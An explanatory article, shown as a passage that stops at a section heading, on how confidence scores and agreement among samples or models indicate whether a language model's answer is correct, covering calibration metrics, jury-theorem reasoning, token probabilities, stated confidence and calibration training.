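# Confidence and agreement as signals of when a language model's answer is correct

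## Calibration, and why agreement counts as evidence

A language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. It produces an answer to nearly any question, and a wrong answer can read as fluently as a right one. A question-answering system that relies on such a model must therefore decide whether to return each answer or abstain and pass the question to a person, a search engine or a stronger model. In *selective question answering*, the system answers only when some score clears a threshold, and *coverage* is the share of questions it answers. The score has to come from the system itself because nobody has yet checked whether the answer is correct.

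*Confidence* is a score for one answer that should rise with the answer's chance of being correct. Examples are the probability that the model assigns to its own words and a figure such as "80% sure" in its reply. *Agreement* is the degree to which several components give the same answer, usually measured as the share that give the most common one. A *component* is any part of a system that can produce its own answer or prediction. For example, each run of a model produces a sample, and samples can differ because the model picks its words partly at random. If four of five samples give "Lisbon" and one gives "Porto", agreement is 0.8. A layer (one of the processing stages inside a model), an expert (a sub-network that handles some of the text), a prompt or a whole model can also be a component.

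*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes confidence, which applies to one specific answer, from uncertainty, which describes how widely a model's belief spreads over all possible answers. Agreement among answers initially describes that spread. It becomes a confidence score when the system assigns the most common answer the share of answers that match it, and that score can be tested like any other confidence score.

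### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. *Calibration* is the match between confidence and accuracy: of the answers with 70% confidence, 70% are correct. If $S$ is the score and $C$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, perfect calibration means

$$\Pr(C=1 \mid S=t)=t \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Calibration does not guarantee that any single answer is correct. As Hu and colleagues point out, a calibrated model is wrong on 30% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence. This is the error rate its score predicts. *Discrimination* is how well a score ranks correct answers above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' numerical values.

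Suppose a system answers 200 questions. It attaches confidence 0.9 to 100 of its answers, and 70 of those are right. It attaches 0.6 to the other 100, and 50 of those are right. The usual measure of calibration, *expected calibration error* (ECE), sorts answers into $M$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin $B_m$, and averages the gaps with weights for bin size:

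$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

The gaps here are 0.2 and 0.1, each bin holds half of the answers, and ECE is 0.15.

If all 200 answers were instead given a confidence of 0.6, ECE would fall to 0, because they would share one bin and 120 of the 200, or 60%, are correct. The new scores would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing which questions to answer, because every answer would have the same score. With the old scores, a user could keep only the 0.9 answers and be right 70% of the time instead of 60%. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) also note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that predicting a dataset's overall accuracy for every item is enough to push ECE toward zero.

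A *reliability diagram* plots each bin as a point, with average confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. A calibrated score puts every point on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. Both points in the example, (0.9, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.5), lie below it. The constant score produces a single point on the diagonal, which shows that it doesn't distinguish between answers. Both the diagram and ECE depend on where the bin edges fall, a choice that authors rarely justify, according to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense. The choice matters because opposite errors cancel inside a bin. If a bin contains ten answers that are overconfident by 0.2 and ten that are underconfident by 0.2, its gap is zero.

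### Brier score, AUROC and the risk-coverage curve

The *Brier score* needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence $\hat p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, coded 1 for correct and 0 for wrong:

$$\mathrm{BS}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat p_i-y_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. It is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that only the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. In the example, the Brier score is 0.255 for the original confidence scores and 0.24 when every answer gets the same constant confidence. If we instead keep the two groups separate and label each with its actual accuracy, 0.7 or 0.5, the Brier score is 0.23, the best of the three.

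*EpiCaR* (2026) notes that the Brier score decomposes into calibration, resolution and uncertainty, and these parts explain the ranking. Uncertainty depends only on the overall accuracy and is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three scorings. Resolution is the average squared distance of the group accuracies from the overall accuracy. It is 0.01 for the original, and it lowers the score. The calibration term is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 0.025 for the original. The original therefore scores 0.24 + 0.025 − 0.01 = 0.255. This is worse than the constant because miscalibration raises the original's score by more than resolution lowers it, even though the original contains information that the constant discards.

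*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, isolates that information. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half:

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\Pr(s^{+}>s^{-})+\tfrac12\Pr(s^{+}=s^{-}).$$

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes AUROC as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly drawn incorrect one, with ties counted as half a win. A coin flip gives 0.5. The example has 120 × 80 = 9,600 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 3,500 of them and ties in 4,600, so AUROC is 5,800/9,600, or about 0.60. Changing the confidence values 0.9 and 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.5 keeps their order, so AUROC doesn't change. The constant score ties every pair, so its AUROC is 0.5.

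Researchers disagree about whether calibration or ranking matters more. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it ignores whether scores can be read as probabilities. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses AUROC for that same reason, since agreement among $K$ samples is a coarse statistic whose precision depends on $K$, and it can rank answers well without being a probability. A system that must act on the scores needs both calibration and good ranking, but AUROC seems better for comparing signals. Recalibration can fit a function afterwards that turns 0.9 into 0.7 and 0.6 into 0.5, but no function can recover a ranking from a score that is the same for every answer.

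The *risk-coverage curve* describes the decision itself. Let the system answer only when confidence is at least $\tau$, and let $N_\tau$ be the number of questions out of $N$ that pass. Then

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{N_\tau}{N},\qquad \text{selective risk}=\frac{\text{wrong answers among the }N_\tau}{N_\tau}.$$

Moving $\tau$ from one end of its range to the other traces the curve. With the original scores the system can answer half of the questions at a risk of 30%, or all of them at 40%. With the constant score it can only drop questions at random, and the risk stays at 40% at every coverage. The area under the curve, AURC, condenses it into one number,

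$$\mathrm{AURC}=\int_0^1 R(\varphi)\,d\varphi,$$

where $R(\varphi)$ is the selective risk at coverage $\varphi$. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) interprets the area as the average selective risk over evenly spaced coverage levels, so lower is better.

| Scores for the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.255 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
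| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.230 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

AURC gives much more weight to errors made with high confidence. If one of 100 answers is wrong, it adds 0.0001 to the area when it has the lowest confidence and about 0.052, some 500 times as much, when it has the highest, because a single error is a large share of the few answers accepted at low coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) regards this weight as excessive and proposes a generalized risk that divides the accepted errors by all questions instead of by the answered ones. With that change, the lowest-confidence error still adds 0.0001, but the highest-confidence error adds 0.01.

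The confidence threshold for answering depends on the penalty for mistakes. If a right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −2, answering gains points on average when calibrated confidence exceeds 2/3. If a wrong answer scores −4, the threshold rises to 0.8. With the smaller penalty, the original and relabelled scores both lead the system to answer the better group, for a gain of 70 − 60 = 10 points, while the constant score makes it abstain throughout and earn nothing. With the larger penalty, the original scores still lead it to answer that group, and it loses 50 points because they assign a confidence of 0.9 where it should be 0.7. The relabelled scores make it abstain in that case, so only they avoid both the missed gain and the loss.

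### Correctness given agreement

Agreement can be evidence even when no component attaches a confidence to its answer. Take two components and a question with four options. Each component is right with probability 0.7 and picks each of the three wrong options with probability 0.1. They err independently, so the answer of one carries no information about the mistakes of the other. Both are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Both give the same wrong answer with probability 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.03. When they agree, the chance that they are right is therefore

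$$\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{agree})=\frac{0.49}{0.49+0.03}\approx 0.94.$$

The gain arises because the second component matches the first 70% of the time when the first is right, but only 10% of the time when it is wrong. A match is therefore seven times as likely when the first answer is right, so it multiplies the odds that the first answer is right by seven, from 7:3 to 49:3.

The two components disagree on 48% of questions, and on those the first component is right 44% of the time. A system that answers only when they agree has a coverage of 52% and a risk of about 6%, compared with a risk of 30% if it answers every question with one component. Agreement alone, used as a confidence score for the first component's answer, has an AUROC of 0.80. However, the share of components that give an answer slightly overstates the probability that it is correct. When both agree, the share is 100%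 but the accuracy is 94%, and when they split, the share is 50% but the first component's accuracy is 44%.

If the second component copies the first component's answer half the time and answers independently otherwise, they agree on the right answer with probability 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.49 = 0.595 and on a wrong one with probability 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.165. They now agree on 76% of questions instead of 52%, but the chance that an agreed answer is right falls from 94% to 0.595/0.76, or about 78%. The AUROC drops to 0.65. If the second component always copies, they always agree, the chance of being right is the 70% that the first component had alone, and the AUROC is 0.50. Even copying one time in ten lowers the chance that an agreed answer is right from 94% to 90%.

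The number of possible answers matters as well. With $k$ options, accuracy $p$ and errors that fall evenly on the wrong options, two independent components that agree are right with probability

$$\frac{p^2}{p^2+\dfrac{(1-p)^2}{k-1}}.$$

The chance of meeting on the right answer does not depend on $k$. The chance of meeting on a wrong one shrinks as the wrong answers multiply. Agreement on a number or a name is in this respect better evidence than agreement on "yes". Copying puts a ceiling on the benefit, because a copied error matches however many alternatives there were. For components that are right 70% of the time:

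| Possible answers | Independent | Second copies half the time | Second always copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 75% | 70% |
| 4 | 94% | 78% | 70% |
| 10 | 98% | 79% | 70% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 80% | 70% |

More components strengthen the inference in the same way. On the four-option question, three independent components that all agree are right 99% of the time. For the two-option case, Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give the probability that a unanimous panel of $K$ independent advisers is right as

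$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^K},\qquad q=1-p.$$

Under these assumptions, the probability that a split panel's majority is correct depends on the margin. They calculate that a panel of 14 advisers, each right 70% of the time, has a correct majority with probability 0.938 before anyone sees the votes, but only 0.845 if the vote is 8 to 6. The table gives the same figure for two components that agree, because six votes on each side cancel and two remain.

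Advisers can also split when nothing has gone wrong. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, yet at least two advisers are on each side about 61% of the time. The winning answer's share of the vote is usually near 0.9, while the probability that it is right is close to 1. Vote share and probability of correctness are therefore different quantities, even in a panel that meets every ideal condition.

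### The conditions behind the inference

The derivation holds only if the components do better than chance and their errors do not coincide. If two components guess at random among four options, they both pick the right one with probability 1/16 and the same wrong one with probability 3/16, so an answer they agree on has a 25% chance of being right, the same as a single guess.

Philosophers worked through this point using witnesses instead of models. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that when unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story is probably true, since "on any other hypothesis than that of truth-telling, this agreement is highly unlikely". A false witness has a vast number of stories to choose from. Lewis thought that each witness still needed some credibility, but Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that independence was enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's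 *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that Lewis was right in the standard probabilistic reading, where agreement can amplify credibility but not create it. If the reports $E_1$ and $E_2$ are independent given the truth or falsity of a claim $A$, and neither report alone changes the probability of $A$, then $\Pr(A\mid E_1,E_2)=\Pr(A)$.

When there are many possible stories, agreement between witnesses can be useful evidence even if each witness is rarely right. Suppose there are 10,000 equally plausible stories, and each of two independent witnesses tells the true one 1% of the time, with errors spread evenly over the rest. A single report has only a 1% chance of being true, but if the two reports match, that chance rises to about 50%.

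When there are more than two options, a voter can be better than chance while being right less than half of the time. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, proved that the right option is the most likely winner of a vote if each independent voter is more likely to choose it than to choose any single wrong option. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, an accuracy above $1/k$ is enough when there are $k$ options. By their figures, if voters choose among three options with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and the first is correct, it wins outright 41% of the time in a group of 11 and 96.5% of the time in a group of 1,001. The condition fails when one wrong option attracts more votes than the right one. Suppose each voter chooses the right option with probability 0.3, one wrong option with probability 0.5 and two others with probability 0.1 each. Two independent voters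 who agree are then right only 25% of the time, compared with 30% for a single voter, and a larger group would choose the wrong option more often.

Components that never communicate can still make correlated errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) calls it a tempting mistake to think otherwise, because jurors who vote in secret have still heard the same witnesses, and a misleading witness pushes them all toward the same verdict. For language models, the shared influence may be overlapping training text, a common misconception or a flaw in the question. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from different developers share some confident wrong answers.

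A benchmark's average accuracy hides this, because the derivation above needs a model's expected accuracy on each question. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, define that as the fraction of correct answers the model would give over unlimited samples. Suppose that on 80% of questions each component is right with probability 0.85 and spreads its errors evenly over three wrong options. On the other 20%, each is right with probability 0.1, and both components' errors all fall on the same wrong option. Each component's average accuracy is still 70%. Two such components, answering without any contact, agree on about 75% of questions and are right on about 78% of those, almost exactly the figures for a component that copies half of the time. The harder 20% of questions account for 96% of the errors they agree on.

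As the panel grows, its most common answer becomes almost certain to be right on ordinary questions and almost certain to be wrong on trap questions, so its accuracy levels off at 80%. Similarly, under the jury theorem that allows for misleading circumstances, a very large group's accuracy is at most the probability that the facts it shares point toward the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

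Copying limits a large panel somewhat differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a classical model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some fixed probability. In the earlier example, with four options and components that are right 70% of the time on their own, a large panel outvotes the leader's mistakes if fewer than 37.5% copy. Above that rate the leader's answer always wins, and the panel is right 70% of the time at any size. When half copy, the winning answer gets about 85% of the votes if the leader is right and about 55% if the leader is wrong, so anyone who knows the copying rate can still tell the two cases apart. Someone who ignored the copying would take the 55% as a modest majority in favour of a correct answer.

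The more widely a model's wrong answers scatter, the less agreement is needed to show that its most common answer is right. *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), a study of models that read charts, gives an exact threshold. Let $p$ be the probability of the right answer and $\beta$ that of the most common wrong one, and call errors diffuse at level $L$ if $\beta\le(1-p)/L$. A wrong answer's share over many independent repetitions then cannot exceed $1/L$, so an answer with a larger long-run share must be right. If errors fall evenly on three wrong options, $L=3$ and the threshold is one third. If all errors fall on one option, $L=1$ and the threshold is 100%, so no level of agreement is enough. With only a few repetitions, the observed share of the most common answer also tends to overstate its long-run share, because that answer leads partly by chance. Measuring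 $L$ requires questions whose answers are already known.

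## Confidence in a single answer

Measuring agreement requires at least two answers. A system with only one answer can still score it using the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the model's output when asked whether the answer is true, or a confidence level the model includes in its reply.

### The probability of the answer's tokens

The fragments of text that a language model predicts are *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and the model gives every possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole answer $Y$ to a question $X$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

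$$P(Y\mid X)=\prod_{i=1}^{|Y|}P(y_i\mid X,y_{<i}).$$

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020) ran an early test of this score in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* For each option in a multiple-choice question, they computed the product of its token probabilities, then divided the highest product by the sum of them all. UnifiedQA, a three-billion-parameter question-answering model, chose the right option 77% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.095. On a harder set, it was right 44% of the time, with an ECE of 0.222. Most of its confidence values were close to 0 or 1.

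The product of the token probabilities shrinks as answers get longer, even when each token's probability stays the same. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.36, and 200 give 0.00004. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found the same problem with a refined score that checks whether each token's likely alternatives would change the meaning, and then multiplies the results. On scientific answers of hundreds or thousands of tokens, the score was near zero for both right and wrong answers.

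Length normalisation replaces the product with an average per token, often the geometric mean $P(Y\mid X)^{1/|Y|}$. This gives 0.95 for both answers above, but it can hide a low probability on the one token that determines whether the answer is correct. Suppose an answer has nine routine tokens at 0.99 and a name at 0.3. The product is 0.27, but the geometric mean is 0.88 because averaging dilutes the name's low probability with the high probabilities of the routine tokens.

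A model's probability for a fact is also split among the fact's different wordings. In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, a man had practised for months for his driving exam, and the model gave the correct description, "devoted", a probability of 0.04 and its synonym "dedicated" 0.94. Adding up the probabilities of several paraphrases of each option lowered ECE only from 0.057 to 0.051 in a model that Jiang and colleagues had already tuned for calibration. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, avoided the problem by labelling the options with letters and using only the probability of each letter. In that format, their largest *base models*, which had learned only to predict text, were well calibrated on a wide range of tests. Free-form answers have no letters, so methods such as semantic entropy group sampled answers by meaning instead.

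Token probabilities are harder to interpret for reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Once the working has reached C as the answer, the model will write C with near certainty. The final token's probability therefore mostly reflects how firmly the last line follows from the working, which may be wrong. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, had planned to test token probabilities against correctness but found that this effect biased the probabilities.

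An inflated confidence score can still rank answers well. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a model to reason and scored each final answer by its average token probability. The ECE was 0.36, but the AUROC was 0.72, the highest of any score they tried on that test.

### P(True)

Kadavath and colleagues also wanted a score for an answer presented without alternatives. When they replaced the last lettered option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration got worse, which suggests that their models had been comparing the options with each other instead of evaluating each one separately.

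The *P(True)* method samples an answer from the model, then builds a new prompt with the question, the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model gives to (A). This choice takes one token however long the answer is, and unusual wording does not automatically lower the score.

Without worked examples in the prompt, most scores were near 50% and poorly calibrated. Twenty examples made them reasonably calibrated, though examples improved calibration more than ranking. Showing the model five of its own samples before asking about one of them also helped, especially for short answers. Models of every size were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the answers came from smaller models. One likely reason is that a model missing the fact needed to answer a question is also missing it when checking its own answer.

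### Stated confidence

Many companies do not release token probabilities, but anyone can ask a model how sure it is. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares several ways of asking. A prompt can request a probability together with the answer (one-stage) or afterwards (two-stage). Either kind can also request several guesses with a probability for each, and the system keeps the most probable guess. The model can also choose from phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". The paper converts these phrases into numbers using either a survey of 123 people or how often the model was right when it used each phrase.

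The table gives the ECE for ChatGPT on trivia (TriviaQA), school science (SciQ) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA).

| Score | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of ten samples that give the answer | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated from samples | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| Stated confidence, one guess | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Stated confidence, four guesses | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |

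Tian and colleagues call the first row the model's conditional probability, but they had to estimate it by sampling, so it measures agreement. Their result shows that stated confidence can be better calibrated than the agreement of ten samples. It does not test token probabilities. Stated confidence improved calibration more than it improved the ranking of correct answers above wrong ones. On SciQ, the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage was 0.752 for the sample share, 0.744 for confidence stated with one guess and 0.763 with four guesses.

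Asking for several guesses affected calibration more than asking for confidence in words instead of numbers. The idea comes from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident after they consider alternatives. Reasoning before a single guess did not improve calibration in these models.

### What post-training does to confidence

Developers turn a base model into an assistant through *post-training*. This usually includes *instruction tuning*, in which the model learns from examples of requests and good replies, and *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which rewards replies that people prefer. In OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base model and the RLHF model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions. Müller and colleagues note that the same report showed the model was less well calibrated after post-training, with a higher ECE.

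Differences between model generations could be even larger. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's answers with an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

The training objective may explain why preference training can make a model less calibrated. A base model is trained with log loss, a proper scoring rule, so it does best when its probabilities match the true frequencies of what comes next. Preference training instead rewards the model for putting its probability on the reply that people like most. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The version with preference training was significantly miscalibrated. The base model and a version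 with instruction tuning alone, both trained with proper losses, were better calibrated.

Müller and colleagues examined the effect on a larger scale, with base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models from several developers. They asked each model to answer with a single letter and recorded the probability it gave each letter. Many instruction-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one letter for almost every question, which the researchers call polarization. Mistral's models were an exception. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't show which stage of training causes polarization.

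Reasoning models differed by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their working, and their probabilities collapsed onto it in the same way. Alibaba's Qwen3 and the DeepSeek-R1 models explored several options first, and their probabilities stayed spread out. Their calibration was about as good as that of base models or better, but their working was much longer.

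It is less clear whether a simple correction can undo the damage. Kadavath and colleagues found that a *temperature* of 2.5 largely fixed the calibration of their RLHF models on three tests. This correction divides the logarithm of each option's probability by 2.5, then converts the results back to probabilities that add up to 1. With two options, 0.9 becomes 0.71 and 0.999 becomes 0.94. Müller and colleagues object that no correction can restore information that polarized scores no longer contain. That is true if the scores are equal, but scores of 0.99 and 0.9999 still rank one answer above the other, even though they look alike on a reliability diagram. Müller and colleagues did not use AUROC as a criterion, so their main results don't show how much of the ranking survives. Damani and colleagues' AUROC of 0.72 shows that a good deal of it sometimes survives.

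The chat format, which marks who wrote each message, may add to the problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only in this format. In it, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense report that these models are significantly more confident in an answer when it is presented as their own than when the user supplies it. Presenting the answer as someone else's may therefore help when measuring P(True). They also blame benchmarks that give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, since developers who optimise for them reward guessing.

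### Stated confidence in recent models

*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on frontier models. Fifteen models answered 200 private multiple-choice questions three times each. For each answer, they also gave their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100, and were told that 25 means a random guess among the four options. The questions cover spatial reasoning, exact calculation, single words from well-known books, and facts that nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. One volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and one minute per question.

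The last column of the table below gives the Brier score for a constant confidence equal to the overall accuracy $p$, which is $p(1-p)$.

| | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 | 0.182 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.3% | 0.124 | 0.191 | 0.220 |
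| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tie on the Brier score for different reasons. Gemini is right more often, but Claude's confidence is a better guide to which of its answers are right. It improves on the constant by 0.079, compared with 0.040 for Gemini and 0.103 for the volunteer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite does worse than the constant, so anyone who knew its overall accuracy would do better to ignore its stated confidence.

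The Brier scores of Anthropic's Opus models improved with each release, from 0.191 for version 4.1 to 0.149 for 4.5 and 0.103 for 4.6. But newer models are not always better, since Flash-Lite was among the most recent and came last. GPT-5's score improved from 0.141 at low reasoning effort to 0.117 at the standard setting. At high effort it was 0.121, which differs from the standard setting's score by less than the variation between runs.

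These results may be too favourable for questions without options. *Mind the Confidence Gap* (Chhikara, 2025) tested nine models on SimpleQA, a set of short, hard factual questions, first without options and then with the right answer among three wrong ones. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73% and its ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.037. If it was overconfident at every confidence level without options, its average confidence there was about 80%. With options, its average confidence must have been between 70% and 77%. Most of the improvement in calibration therefore came from higher accuracy, since confidence changed little.

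Michael and colleagues studied how overconfidence varies with question difficulty in a preregistered experiment. Across 11 models, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school admission test and on spotting false answers, and mostly underconfident on easier science and reading questions. Psychologists call this pattern in people the *hard-easy effect*. It arises when confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. A model's measured overconfidence therefore depends heavily on how hard the test was.

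Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so the authors built *LifeEval*, which varies difficulty and keeps the task the same. The model reads a person's sex and an age that the person has already reached. It guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability:

$$\Pr(\hat y-r\le y\le \hat y+r \mid y\ge a,\ \text{sex}),$$

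where $y$ is the age at death, $\hat y$ the guess, $r$ the margin and $a$ the age already reached. The best possible guesses would succeed 56.8% of the time on average.

With a margin of one year, the models stated 34.2% on average and the true figure was 9.6%. With 20 years they stated 80.5% and the true figure was 92.0%. Five reasoning models did much better than six ordinary chat models:

| Average on LifeEval | Reasoning models | Chat models |
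|---|---|---|
| Chance that the guess is right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Stated confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
| ECE | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Correlation of confidence with the true chance | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Rise in overconfidence per unit of difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

The guesses were almost equally good, so the gap comes from the confidence. A value near 1 in the last row means confidence hardly changes with difficulty. Claude Haiku 3, an older chat model, scored 0.996, with an average confidence of 80%. LifeEval probably favours reasoning models, though, because a model can calculate the correct confidence from what it knows about life expectancy. It can't do a similar calculation to check whether a name it recalls is the right one.

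Müller and colleagues found much worse results with 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. They collected 685,000 long answers to science and mathematics questions from seven datasets and scored the same answers in four ways. The instruction-tuned models tended to state one of a few high confidence values, which did not correlate with accuracy. P(True) was near 1 for many models whether the answer was right or not. Only agreement among ten samples was well calibrated. Their main summary gives every confidence bin equal weight, so a few unusual answers can count as much as thousands of typical ones. Still, the contrast with ConfidenceBench is large, and the choice of model probably explains much of it. Even in this study, the gpt-oss models stated more useful confidence on the hardest questions.

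### The chance of solving the question again

A system that decides how many times a model should attempt a question needs an estimate of the chance that another attempt will be correct. Yang and colleagues use *capability calibration* for the match between a confidence score and this chance, and *response calibration* for the match between a score and the correctness of one given answer. If a model is right on 60% of its attempts at a question, the ideal score is 0.6 for capability calibration, while for response calibration it is 1 for each right attempt and 0 for each wrong one.

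For a score $s$, a chance of success $\mu$ and an outcome $C$ of 1 or 0, the two errors are related by

$$(s-\mu)^2=\mathbb{E}\bigl[(s-C)^2\bigr]-\mu(1-\mu).$$

In the example, a score of 0.9 has an expected response error of 0.33 and a capability error of 0.33 − 0.24 = 0.09. A score of 0.6 has no capability error, but its expected response error is still 0.24, because some attempts are correct and others are not.

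If a single attempt succeeds with probability $\mu$, the chance that at least one of $k$ independent attempts succeeds is $1-(1-\mu)^k$, which is 97% for four attempts at $\mu=0.6$. The result of one attempt is a poor estimate of $\mu$. Yang and colleagues predicted the success rate of the small model Qwen3-8B over 64 attempts at competition mathematics problems. Predictions from the true result of one attempt had a mean squared error of 0.154. A *probe*, a linear function of the model's internal activations before it answers, had an error of 0.013 and took less compute to run than generating a single token.

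The same quantity shows where extra attempts are worthwhile. A second attempt raises the chance of at least one success by $\mu(1-\mu)$, which is 0.09 when $\mu$ is 0.9, 0.21 when it is 0.3, and 0.01 when it is 0.01. Extra attempts therefore help most on questions of middling difficulty. They are of little use, however, unless something can recognise a correct attempt, such as a test that runs the model's code.

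Asking a model in advance whether it can answer a question works only for some models. On TriviaQA, the capability Brier score of stated confidence (lower is better) was 0.120 for gpt-oss-20b and 0.246 for Qwen3-8B. Random confidence values would have scored 0.264 and 0.287. On SimpleQA, a version of P(True) that asks whether the model can answer the question scored 0.601 for Qwen3-8B, about twice as high as random values. A correction fitted on labelled questions reduced this to 0.028, probably in large part by lowering every confidence value, since the model usually fails on SimpleQA.

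Kadavath and colleagues had already trained models to predict this chance, which they called P(IK), for "I know". They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and trained an extra output of the model to predict the share that were right. On new trivia questions, this output separated the questions the model mostly got right from the rest with an AUROC of 0.864. The AUROC was 0.624 on school mathematics, and calibration on unfamiliar tasks was often poor.

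### Training for calibrated confidence

Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a sure answer, and the model loses nothing by sounding certain. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence $q$ as well, and subtracted the Brier error from the reward:

$$R=C-(q-C)^2.$$

If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, where it is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model does best to give its most probable answer and state its true chance of being right. Log loss would not work in place of the Brier term, because the model would then do better to give a deliberately wrong answer whenever its best one had less than about a 65% chance of being right. For example, an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with a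 confidence of 0, would earn 0, while an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with a confidence of 50%, would earn about −0.19 on average.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on questions that require facts from two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from many examples. With the ordinary reward, the model was right 63.0% of the time, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. It would have had the same scores if it had claimed 100% confidence every time. With the calibrated reward, accuracy was 62.1%, ECE fell to 0.03 and AUROC rose to 0.69. In a separate experiment on mathematics, ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10.

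The benefit carried over only in part to subjects outside the training data. On six other question sets, training with the ordinary reward made calibration worse, raising the ECE from the base model's 0.40 to 0.46. The calibrated reward brought it down to 0.21, with slightly higher accuracy. A second model, trained to judge the answers, had an ECE of 0.24 at best. An average gap of 21 percentage points between stated confidence and accuracy is still too large to treat the stated confidence as a probability on unfamiliar questions.

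## Agreement among repeated samples

A system can also ask a model the same question several times and count how often the answers match. *Self-consistency* is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Researchers also use the word for the practice of returning that answer, which amounts to a majority vote among the samples.

### From samples to a score

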